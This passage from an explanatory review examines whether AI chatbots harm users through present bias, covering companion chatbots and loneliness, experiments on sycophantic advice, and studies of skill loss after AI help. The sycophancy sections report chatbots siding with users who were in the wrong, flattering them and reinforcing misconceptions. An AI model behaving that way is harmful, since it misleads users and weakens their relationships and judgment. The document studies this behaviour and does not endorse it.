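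AI companions can relieve loneliness in the short term and still do harm in the long term. De Freitas and colleagues measured how lonely people felt within minutes of a chat, while Li measured whether people were lonelier after two weeks. Someone's mood can improve after each conversation without their getting any closer to having a friend.

The answer also depends on what the chatbot replaces. De Freitas and colleagues found that talking to a chatbot was better than sitting alone, while Li found that it was worse than talking to a fellow student. Dunn compares chatbots to potato chips, which are fine for someone starving with no other food but a poor replacement for proper meals. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the same session can be a benefit or a loss depending on W, the value of what the user could have been doing instead.

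Present bias could lead someone to choose the chatbot when a friend is available. Suppose an evening with a chatbot is 5 units more pleasant at the time than one with a friend, because it takes no arranging and carries no risk of an argument, but the evening with the friend is worth 7 units more later, because it keeps the friendship going. With β = 0.6, a user planning the day before favours the friend by 0.6 × 7 − 0.6 × 5 = 1.2. On the evening itself, the comparison is 0.6 × 7 − 5 = −0.8, so the user chooses the chatbot. If no friend is free, the user has a better evening by chatting and gives up nothing later.

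Chatbots can also encourage human contact. In an experiment described by the Association for Psychological Science, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the rest talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to go on to have the real conversation.

No experiment has yet taken a companion away from people who rely on it for company and measured what happens to their friendships. Zhao and colleagues took AI away from established users, but those users mostly wanted help with tasks. The trials that provided companions lasted weeks and involved a few minutes of use a day. People who spend whole evenings with a companion may be most at risk of losing human contact, but the evidence about them comes from surveys, in which cause and effect are hard to separate. The trials were also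 too short to detect any slower effects, such as flattery making friends seem less satisfying by comparison.

It is also unclear whether displaced contact is a narrow internality. In the example above, the user knows what the friendship is worth and plans to keep it up. But De Freitas and colleagues cite research showing that people avoid deep conversations with strangers because they expect a cool response, yet feel more connected than they predicted when they do have them. Someone who underestimates how rewarding human company will be may choose the chatbot even without present bias.

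The users in Zhao and colleagues' trial seem especially likely to have been unaware that an assistant might affect their social lives. Hardly anyone who asks one for a recipe considers whether using it will make them lonelier, so they have no plan to break. If the assistants did reduce their human contact, most of that loss was probably an internality only in the broad sense. None of these trials recorded in advance how much time people wanted to spend with friends, so they can't show how many had meant to call someone but opened the app instead.

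## Does sycophantic advice harm the people who like it?

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they were right to walk out of a family dinner may get an answer that feels good but prolongs the quarrel. In theory, flattery can keep people from noticing the harm it does, but a flattering chatbot may also tell them something useful. Experiments have found both harm and benefit, depending partly on what people discussed and what researchers compared the chatbot with.

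### Siding with people in the wrong

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often chatbots side with people who have behaved badly. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. In every case, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 leading models endorsed the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

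The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that did one or the other.

After the live chats, people whose chatbot had endorsed them rated themselves roughly 5.2 out of 7 for being in the right, compared with 4.2 for the others. They were also 10% less willing to apologise, put things right or change their own behaviour. The effects were larger for imagined conflicts. When people wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had been flattered apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised. Yet people rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again.

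The live chats don't show whose view was more accurate. In a 2025 preprint of the paper, the researchers explain that they asked about ambiguous conflicts, where people's views could still shift, so some of those who became surer of themselves may have been right. Reddit users had given a clear verdict on the imagined conflicts, but no participant stood to lose a real friend over them. When someone owes an apology and never makes it, the other person bears part of the harm, and that part is an externality.

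### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a longer trial to look for harm to users' own social lives. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports it alongside four smaller studies, with 3,075 participants across all five. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user might be acting unwisely. Because ordinary models tend to flatter, they built the neutral chatbot by having a second model remove any validation from its replies.

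People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations, found the conversations more helpful and felt better understood than people who talked to the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 for the neutral group. That difference of 0.20 standard deviations would move a typical person from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, so the sycophantic chatbot apparently made that time less satisfying without reducing it.

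The most likely reason is that other people seemed less understanding by comparison. Participants felt 0.56 points better understood by people than by the AI when the chatbot was neutral, but only 0.13 points when it was sycophantic, mainly because they felt better understood by the sycophantic chatbot than by the neutral one. In a separate study of 592 people, a single sycophantic conversation led participants to expect that it would take more effort for a friend, relative or partner to understand them, and to feel less need to discuss the problem further.

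These effects are small, and satisfaction wasn't one of the trial's four main outcomes. Flattery changed only one of those, making people relatively more inclined to ask the chatbot for advice rather than friends or family. It didn't significantly affect how well they felt other people understood them, how humble they were about their own opinions or how they rated themselves against the average person. It made no difference to their general mood either. The trial can't show whether flattery lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral conversations raised it, because participants without a chatbot filled in only the first and last surveys, while the others reported their satisfaction weekly.

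### Thirty decisions

The best evidence that sycophantic advice can help comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how to invest some money or how much tax someone owes. Real money depended on 24 of the 30. Each decision had three steps:

1. The participant read the problem and said which way they were leaning.
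2. They talked to an ordinary chatbot for about three minutes, talked to one with instructions to make them feel confident in their leaning, or went straight on without a chat.
3. They made their final choice.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It flattered people, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported the way they were already leaning. But it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart. The chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, with each side moving about 0.11 towards the other. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82.3% had predicted that it would widen the gap.

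Part of the narrowing may be an artefact, because three of the decisions had only two options, so a person already leaning towards one could only stay there or move back. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced those choices with people's confidence in each option, the narrowing fell to 0.13. But on problems with a correct answer, people's errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations, so the chatbot wasn't just making them choose more randomly.

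With the more sycophantic chatbot, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the two sides ended up about as far apart as they did without a chat. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, the sycophantic chatbot made people more certain of their answers but improved their accuracy less, although the difference in accuracy was not always statistically significant.

### Why the findings differ

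Each experiment compared sycophantic advice with something different.

| Study | What people discussed | Compared with | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A conflict with another person | A chatbot that criticised them | One reply or one chat |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Personal problems | A chatbot that took no side | 12 chats in three weeks |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Decisions, mostly with money at stake | No chatbot | About three minutes per decision |

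Cheng and colleagues' results could mean that flattery made people stubborn, that criticism made them contrite, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues have some evidence that criticism matters. In a further study of 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. But Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, comparing flattery with neutral replies understates the harm flattery does.

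What people have at stake probably matters too. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment had chosen their initial leaning only moments earlier and could change it without embarrassment, whereas someone who has quarrelled with a sister has a view of themselves to defend. The chatbot narrowed the gap about as much on moral decisions, such as sharing money with a stranger, as on others, so the moral content of a decision doesn't seem to be what matters. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that flattery could do more harm where people's identity or ego is involved.

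Two experiments suggest that flattery can do harm in analytical conversations as well as emotional ones. Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people with a version of the number game. An unmodified chatbot made it harder for players to discover the rule and inflated their confidence about as much as one told to flatter them. Players discovered the rule five times as often when they saw unbiased examples. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025), novices tried to fix faulty machine-learning programs with a chatbot's help. A highly sycophantic chatbot reinforced their misconceptions, and they did badly.

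A better explanation is how much contrary information people receive. An agreeable helper in the number game supplies none. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary chatbot was polite about people's leanings, but more than a third of the points it raised went against them. The share of its arguments that supported those leanings predicted its effect on choices better than its flattery did. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) similarly reports that, in conversations that changed people's attitudes, one-sided facts made their views more extreme and certain, while validation made the conversations more enjoyable.

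Differences in how sycophantic the chatbots were may reconcile some of the results. In Conlon and Schwardmann's data, raising the share of supporting arguments from 62% to 77% removed the benefit. If that trend continued well beyond the range they tested, a chatbot that raised only supporting arguments would push the two sides about 0.2 standard deviations further apart. Cheng and colleagues told their sycophantic chatbot to treat whatever the user had done as justified. They checked that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did at the time, even though the instruction sounds extreme.

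The experiments also measured different things. Conlon and Schwardmann recorded choices a few minutes after a chat. People's choices moved closer together, but their confidence that their original leaning was correct barely changed, so a study of attitudes alone might have missed the benefit. Cheng and colleagues recorded beliefs and intentions, but didn't check whether anyone later apologised to a real friend. A chatbot could improve someone's tax estimate today and still leave them less satisfied with their friends three weeks later.

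### Do people want more flattery?

In another of Ibrahim and colleagues' studies, 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, without being told which was which. When asked which one they would like to continue with, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They tended to say it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it had given the most useful advice.

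Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, by contrast, slightly preferred the less sycophantic chatbot. They rated the more sycophantic one as a little less useful and enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want to use it again, against an average of 65%. They also didn't seek out the chatbot for the decisions where it was most likely to push them further towards the option they already favoured.

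The two results are consistent because the studies offered people different alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues offered a chatbot with all the validation removed, while Conlon and Schwardmann offered an ordinary one, which was already flattering. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. Two versions were instructed to flatter, one was instructed to put accuracy first, and one had no special instructions.

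Removing flattery lowered approval. The accuracy-first version scored 0.78 points lower than the unmodified one for respect on a 5-point scale, and 0.64 points lower for satisfaction. The flattering versions scored no better than the unmodified one, although with only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small gain. The unmodified model was already sycophantic, choosing the answer that matched the user's stated view 72% of the time in one test with two possible answers.

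The accuracy-first version may also have had a colder tone, so people didn't necessarily dislike its accuracy. They also didn't see how much accuracy they were giving up. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version still had 82% of its answers right at the end, compared with 60% for the unmodified version and 9% for the most flattering one. In the conversations with real people, however, the versions didn't differ significantly in how often participants changed their opinions. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails with feedback from the chatbot, and the final emails were about equally good whichever version they used.

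People seem to like a certain level of flattery best, and that level varies with the subject. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) had about 1,000 people rate replies that ranged from critical to effusive. Trust and perceived competence were highest for neutral or mildly supportive replies and fell as the flattery increased, though they fell less in some personal disputes. For conflicts within personal relationships, people even found the most effusive replies warmer than merely flattering ones.

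If ordinary chatbots are already near the level of flattery users prefer, developers have little reason to increase it and risk lower ratings if they reduce it. That would explain why Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant upward trend in sycophancy since 2024 across 54 other models. But they tested only each model's first reply to the same 30 decisions. When Yu and Rau tested ten models on real conflicts, the replies were more sycophantic for personal conflicts than for conflicts at work. A steady level of sycophancy in economic decisions may therefore be weak evidence about advice on a marriage.

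### Who notices?

Yu and Rau's participants could tell the levels of flattery apart, but they read several replies in a row, about problems that weren't their own. People find flattery harder to recognise when it is about them and they have nothing to compare it with. Cheng and colleagues' participants often described a chatbot that had merely echoed them as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Rathje and colleagues found that people considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased and disagreeable ones highly biased. Most of the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* said they hadn't noticed the sycophancy.

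Some users notice when a chatbot is flattering them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* draws on Reddit posts and comments from the second half of 2025. One user tested ChatGPT by proposing business ideas they knew were bad, and it supported every one. Others pretended to be a different person, asked the same question in several ways or compared the answer with another chatbot's. Some who noticed the flattery switched to another model or wrote standing instructions asking for criticism.

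Those instructions resemble a commitment device, since the user arranges in advance to hear things they may not welcome later. But people also write them because praise wastes their time. The posts can't show how common either motive is, because people who never notice flattery don't post about it.

Other Reddit users wanted the affirmation, especially those dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation. Some may know full well that they are getting comfort rather than an impartial opinion. Comfort may matter more to someone who has nobody else to talk to.

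### A known cost or an unseen one

If users already know that a chatbot may mislead them and accept this in return for comfort, a warning should change very little. If they don't know, a warning should make them more wary of the chatbot and less convinced by it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, with 2,610 people who each discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. Others saw the same warning with an added line about harm to relationships and well-being.

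Both warnings made people trust the chatbot less, see it as less objective and feel less inclined to return. The effects were between 0.11 and 0.18 standard deviations, so at least some people apparently learned something from the warnings that they hadn't taken into account. But people remained about as sure they had been in the right, and about as unwilling to make amends. A banner that said only that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on any outcome.

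The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two warnings reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, not much less than their effect on perceived objectivity. The true effect could be as large as 0.20, but even that would be modest compared with the gap between flattered and criticised participants in Cheng and colleagues' live-chat study, which was about 0.6 standard deviations by a rough calculation.

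A user can know that chatbots flatter people and still not notice when one has misled them about a quarrel. Cheng and colleagues found something similar. People who were told that a reply came from an AI rather than a human trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

Some users do seem to choose sycophancy knowingly. The people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot had just tried two alternatives, and they chose it largely because they felt it understood them and was easy to talk to. Few people compare chatbots this way before asking for advice in everyday life. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations with Claude could reflect "a robust human desire to defer". A person who really wants to hand over a decision isn't making a mistake just because an observer would prefer they didn't.

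None of these experiments shows that present bias is the cause. A present-biased user who understood the harm would choose a frank adviser for next week and a flattering one for tonight, but the researchers didn't ask people to choose for both dates. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey in which people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. People who want the truth may use a flattering chatbot because they think it is objective, so the survey doesn't show that they knowingly abandon a plan once they start chatting.

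Most users probably do not notice the harm from sycophantic advice, so it is an internality only in the broad sense. The effect on friendships may be the hardest to recognise. A person who finds dinner with friends slightly less satisfying after three weeks of conversations with an agreeable chatbot has little reason to blame the chatbot.

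## Does help from AI weaken skill and persistence?

A student who copies an answer from a chatbot usually knows they have skipped the practice, whereas few people would suspect that a chatbot had made dinner with friends less satisfying. Lost skill is therefore a clear example of an internality, provided that the help weakens the skill and the student will need it later.

### Three problems alone

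*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 Americans from an online research platform. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. A randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone was given three more problems to do alone. They could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of low persistence.

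The second experiment repeated the first with some improvements. The third used reading questions like those in American college entrance tests, five with help and three without. Each experiment took about 15 minutes.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone: earlier AI help | Solved alone: no AI help | Skipped: earlier AI help | Skipped: no AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
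| Fractions, repeated | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could reach three by copying its answers. This excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the weaker participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everyone before the AI appeared, and the gap in solving shrank from 17 points to 6. The gap in skipping became small enough to be due to chance. The evidence that AI help makes people give up is therefore fairly weak for fractions. It is stronger for reading, though the reading experiment was small.

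Skipped problems counted as unsolved. In all three experiments, they account for about half of the gap in solve rates, and wrong answers account for the rest.

Participants also earned the same fee whatever they answered. According to a comment on Glessmer's (2026) blog post *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, this rewarded finishing quickly, and people who had just lost their AI had little reason to start thinking. The control group earned the same flat fee, so pay alone can't explain the difference between the groups, but people might well persist more in a real exam.

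The simplest explanation is that the AI group missed practice. One of the three final fraction problems exactly repeated an earlier one, which the control group had already tackled unaided. Liu and colleagues suggest that a run of instant answers also changes people's expectations, so working alone feels slower and harder and asking for help again becomes more tempting. That would be habit formation, but because they tested people immediately, they can't tell whether the feeling lasts until the next day.

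### Hints and answers

In the second experiment, people with the AI also reported how they had used it.

| Use of the AI | Share of the AI group | Solved before | Solved after | Skipped after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 76% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 71% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 78% | 89% | 7% |
| No AI available (control group) | – | 76% | 77% | 7% |

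(The "before" figures come from subtracting each group's average change, so they may be a point out.)

People who asked the AI for hints did about as well afterwards as people who never had it, and the losses were mostly among those who asked for answers. The groups had similar scores beforehand, so the people who asked for answers weren't simply worse at fractions. But people chose how to use the AI, and those who wanted to get the study over with would probably have asked for answers and then skipped problems anyway.

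*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles: people asked for help more when requests cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help stopped. How much they learned depended more on how much reasoning they did themselves than on how often they asked.

### A tutor that withholds the answer

A school experiment avoided self-selection by assigning different kinds of AI at random. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 with nearly a thousand high-school students as they practised maths. According to The Hechinger Report, the students were in Turkey and had four 90-minute practice sessions, each on a different topic. Some classes used an ordinary chatbot, others used a tutor version told to give hints instead of answers, and the rest had no AI.

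The ordinary chatbot raised students' scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor by 127%. In a test without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised alone. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as those who had practised alone, so the tutor prevented the harm, but its advantage during practice led to no visible gain in the test.

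The two versions also differed in accuracy, because the researchers gave the tutor the correct solutions, while the ordinary chatbot answered only half of the problems correctly. Some students may have done badly because they had learned wrong methods, and the experiment can't separate this from the effect of copying. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, which would remove one source of harm. But Liu and colleagues' assistant had the right answers, and people still did worse after using it.

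AI tutoring can also raise scores in tests that students take without AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, half the classes used Gemini in about half their maths lessons. The teacher set the goals and opening questions, students worked with Gemini in pairs, and the class then discussed what they had learned. Gemini asked a guiding question in 76% of its messages and gave a direct solution in 2%.

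These classes ended up 0.26 standard deviations ahead of the others, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. The plausible range is wide, from 0.03 to 0.49. Google has an interest in the result, but an outside firm wrote and ran the tests. The gain also can't be credited to the software alone, because the trial tested the teacher, partner and software only in combination. Students who were already good at maths gained most. *AI Meets the Classroom* (Lehmann, 2024) likewise found that chatbots widened the gap between students with more and less prior knowledge.

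Ordinary chatbots don't always cause harm either. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 210 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ChatGPT scored 0.25 standard deviations higher on a test straight afterwards and 0.27 higher a week later. They also broke the test rules more often, which may have inflated their scores a little. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* reports another positive result, from an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke in which 334 university students prepared for an economics exam.

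The difference is probably due to what the AI replaced. In Contractor and Reyes' experiment, students with access to AI spent less time writing and more time reading and looking things up. 44% of them used it to explain difficult ideas and only 16% used it to draft text. Practising fractions consists mostly of solving them, so an AI that solves them takes away most of the practice. Contractor and Reyes warn that students who use AI to get through problem sets faster could still learn less overall.

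Most of these experiments involved little AI use compared with years of schooling. Liu and colleagues' participants had access to AI for a few minutes, Bastani and colleagues' students for six hours and the Sierra Leone classes for about 15 hours. At least one loss persisted after the experiment, though. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial by Barcaui in which 120 people studied with or without a chatbot. On a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot users scored 11 percentage points lower.

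### Do learners see it coming?

According to The Hechinger Report, students in Bastani and colleagues' study who used the ordinary chatbot didn't think it had made them learn less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done much better on the test than they had. For these students, the lost skill was therefore an internality mainly in the broad sense.

Chess players seem to have understood the harm much better. INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning* describes a 12-week training programme that Poulidis, Bastani and Bastani ran for more than 200 chess club members. Everyone played on the same app, which alerted them when a position contained an important opportunity. The only difference, according to *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, was that a randomly chosen group also had a button that revealed the best move.

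Players with the help button improved by 30% and those without it by 64%, a gap that was still there weeks later. Players with the button also completed 24% fewer training games, but that can't explain the whole gap. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, playing 24% fewer would have cut it from 64% to about 49%, not 30%. The losses came from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the player's ability, while asking for help with trivial or hopeless positions did little damage.

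Players pressed the button about five times a game in the first week and 11 times a game in the last week. In interviews, they said they knew that overusing it would hurt their learning. One said the button "won't win me games against humans later on", according to Knowledge at Wharton. Glessmer reports that "no tips" was the most popular answer when players with the button were asked what kind of training they would choose in future, with 40% picking it.

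This is the best evidence so far that AI can cause a narrow internality. The players valued the skill and knew how the button affected it, but they still pressed the button, and many would have given up the option to do so. INSEAD Knowledge concludes that they "weren't naive about AI's risks", but they may still have been naive in O'Donoghue and Rabin's sense if they wrongly expected to stop pressing the button next week.

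Even so, nobody seems to have recorded how often the players planned to use the button before they started. Some may have learned its drawbacks only by using it. Players also gave up nothing by choosing "no tips" in a survey, whereas Allcott and colleagues' participants kept their limits for weeks. Habit may not fully explain the rise in requests, since the app matched opponents to each player's level and players may therefore have faced harder games over time.

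Surveys conflict on what students want from an AI tutor. *Help Me, But Don't Track Me* (2026) found that only 3% of 330 students wanted it to give the correct answer directly, and over half said it never should. But 68% of the programming students in *Design Implications for Student and Educator Needs in AI-Supported Programming Learning Tools* (2026) preferred direct help. The surveys asked different students different questions, so they can't show whether present bias leads the same student to hold both views at different times.

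Asking AI for the answer can also be part of a sensible plan. Students in *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026) had more homework than time and wanted to decide for themselves which problems deserved careful thought. If a student plans on Sunday to copy the geography answers and work through the physics problems, and does so on Monday, the copying is not due to present bias.

### If the tool will always be there

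It is reasonable to let a skill lapse if you will never need it. Suppose that keeping up a skill takes 6 units of effort now, and that lacking it when it is needed would mean a loss of 100 units later. If the chance of needing it is 2%, the expected loss is only 2, and even a patient person should let the skill go. If the chance is 8%, the expected loss is 8, so a patient person practises, but someone with β = 0.6 counts that loss as only 4.8 and doesn't. If the chance is 20%, both practise. In this example, present bias changes the decision only when the chance of needing the skill is between 6% and 10%.

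For most adults, long division is well below that range. Calculators are cheap and everywhere, and they don't make mistakes. Children are a harder case, because they need some skills to learn others. Liu and colleagues point out that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, so a calculator can do the sums for a student without teaching what the student would learn by doing them.

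The argument is also weaker when the tool sometimes fails. The Hechinger Report recounts that the US Federal Aviation Administration advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they could still fly when it malfunctioned. Pilots tend to know when autopilot has failed, but a chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, and users may need the skill they have lost to tell the difference. In the study by Bastani and colleagues, half of the answers students got from the ordinary chatbot were wrong, and the students who relied on it most were probably the least able to identify the errors.

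People who can't check a tool's answers also tend to underestimate how often they need to. In the example, someone might put the chance of needing the skill at 2% when it is 20%, and let the skill lapse because they misjudged the odds, not because they were impatient. More reliable tools make this mistake less harmful, as long as the tools' errors become rarer faster than they become more serious.

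Economists might still expect that having access to AI can't hurt someone who understands it, since they are free not to use it. Fudenberg and Levine (2026), in *Taking the Easy Way Out*, show that this holds in their model for a person without self-control problems, but not for someone who finds temptation tiring. They consider a junior researcher who can do a quick project that pays now or a long one that pays more later. Working alone builds skill, and delegating to AI doesn't. What an action is worth is

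u = r − α(τ − r)² + δr′

where r is its expected payoff now, r′ is its expected payoff next period, τ (tau) is the largest expected payoff available now, and α (alpha) is how hard the person finds it to resist.

Suppose α is 1 and success on a quick project is worth 1. A beginner succeeds 40% of the time alone and 80% of the time with AI. The long project gives no immediate reward, so choosing it means resisting the quick project's expected reward. Without AI, that reward is 0.4, and resisting it reduces the value of choosing the long project by 0.4², or 0.16. With AI available, the reward is 0.8 and the reduction is 0.64. If success on the long project is worth 3 after discounting, the value of doing it unaided falls from 1.2 − 0.16 = 1.04 to 1.2 − 0.64 = 0.56. A beginner who does the long project unaided is therefore worse off when AI is available, even if they never use it.

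Present bias alone doesn't produce this effect, because β lowers the weight of later rewards but doesn't make it unpleasant to turn down an immediate one. Either account could explain why the chess players wished to have no button. Fudenberg and Levine also find cases where AI leads people to acquire skill, because it makes remaining a beginner less attractive.

Their basic model assumes that a skilled person works better without AI. If AI outperforms even skilled people, learning to do the work unaided is much less valuable, and the main skill that stays valuable is judging the result. People may lose that skill too if they delegate everything. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned an unfamiliar code library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz about the library than those who worked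 without it, and they didn't finish significantly faster.

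## Is the cause weak self-control or something else?

A chatbot can harm even people with perfect self-control. They may use it too much because they don't know what it does to them, because everyone around them uses one, or because it has changed what they want. The five earlier predictions can help distinguish present bias from these other causes, though researchers have tested few of the predictions on chatbots.

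### Plans and actual use

Present bias would lead people to use a chatbot more than they had wanted to beforehand. Padiyath, Shen and Ericson (2026), in *Self-Regulated Personal Contracts as a Harm Reduction Approach to Generative AI*, came close to testing this with 217 students on a university Python course. In the second week, students wrote their own rules for using AI, such as asking for help only after trying alone for 30 or 40 minutes. They looked back at the rules after each of two midterm exams. Nobody enforced the rules, and students earned marks just for filling in the forms.

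Of the 185 students who completed the last form, 21 said they had valued their rules but dropped them under pressure, and 23 said they had forgotten about them. Present bias predicts that people will drop a valued rule when tempted, but not that they will forget it, which a reminder might fix. Lapses near a deadline are harder to interpret. One student turned to AI after starting an assignment "way too last minute", and by then it may have been the best choice left. Any lapse in self-control came days earlier, when the student put off starting. The students were also reporting to their own teachers, so the true number of lapses could be higher.

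Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations when using AI Teaching Assistants*, gave programming students an AI tutor that withheld solutions unless they pressed a button marked "See Solution". Half of the 885 students pressed it for at least one of three problems, and 14% pressed it for all three. Students who pressed it every time averaged 66 in supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never did. Some students blamed their use of the button on a lack of self-regulation, while others mentioned time pressure, curiosity or needing help.

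Nobody asked the students beforehand whether they meant to use the button, so we can't tell how many of them broke a resolution by pressing it. They may also have pressed it to get a better-informed answer, because the unrestricted tutor received the text of the problem and the restricted one did not. Students who began on the last day were no more likely to press it than most of those who had started earlier, which counts against deadline pressure as the main reason.

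Failed attempts to quit would be stronger evidence of weak self-control. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* describes a study of 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted to a chatbot or worried that they might be. The researchers compared the posts with six components of behavioural addiction, including relapse. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a questionnaire that covers failed attempts to cut back. Some users feel they have lost control, but the Reddit study can't show how common this is because it only included posts by people who already suspected an addiction.

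People can also feel dependent on chatbots without wanting to stop using them. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani et al., 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, and 74 agreed that they were dependent. Yet the typical answer among those 74 to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a 4-point scale, on the side of disagreement. Many apparently meant that they used chatbots a lot and had no great wish to use them less. One participant did describe something like present bias, resorting to chatbots "too quickly" despite knowing that it would probably be better to do the work unaided.

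The dependent group differed from the rest in how often they used chatbots, but not significantly in how long their sessions lasted. For general assistants, the overlong sessions that Kleinberg and colleagues model may therefore matter less than the many small decisions to open the app.

This evidence gives the prediction some support where people use AI to study. For companion apps, the only close test is the farewell experiment, in which people stayed for about a minute after saying goodbye. Nobody seems to have asked companion users in advance how many evenings they wanted to spend on the app.

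### Limits, habits and second thoughts

People who foresee their own present bias should want limits on their later use. One of Padiyath and colleagues' students proposed a screen-time limit for AI, and another wanted a tool that would question students before giving them code. Many of the chess players also said they would rather train without their help button. But neither the students nor the players gave anything up by saying so. No one seems yet to have offered chatbot users a binding cap and asked what they would pay for it, as Allcott and colleagues did for social media.

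People may have a use for such products even though they are scarce. *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (2018) points out that private institutions often force people to do what they would otherwise put off, without advertising that they do so. A supervised exam without AI, like the midterms on the Python course, has a similar effect. A student who would never pay to lock a chatbot may still study harder on a course that ends with such an exam.

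The evidence that use leads to more use is mixed, because self-reports and usage records disagreed in Zhao and colleagues' trial. Even clear evidence of this effect wouldn't establish weak self-control, because the rational addict in Becker and Murphy's model also forms habits.

Present bias also implies that people will rate a conversation less highly once its costs have arrived. To test this, researchers would need to ask the same people to rate the same conversation twice, and apparently none have. Claude's users gave low ratings to conversations they had come to regret, but that compares different people. Ratings of warm chatbots fell during Kirk and colleagues' trial, but participants were rating a new conversation each time. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey of 283 people with mental health problems, some of whom reported regret, over-reliance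 and social withdrawal, but nobody knows how they would have rated their conversations at the time.

The prediction that naive users are harmed most is also untested. A test would need each person's forecast of their own use, a record of their actual use and a measure of harm some months later.

### What would you take to give up AI?

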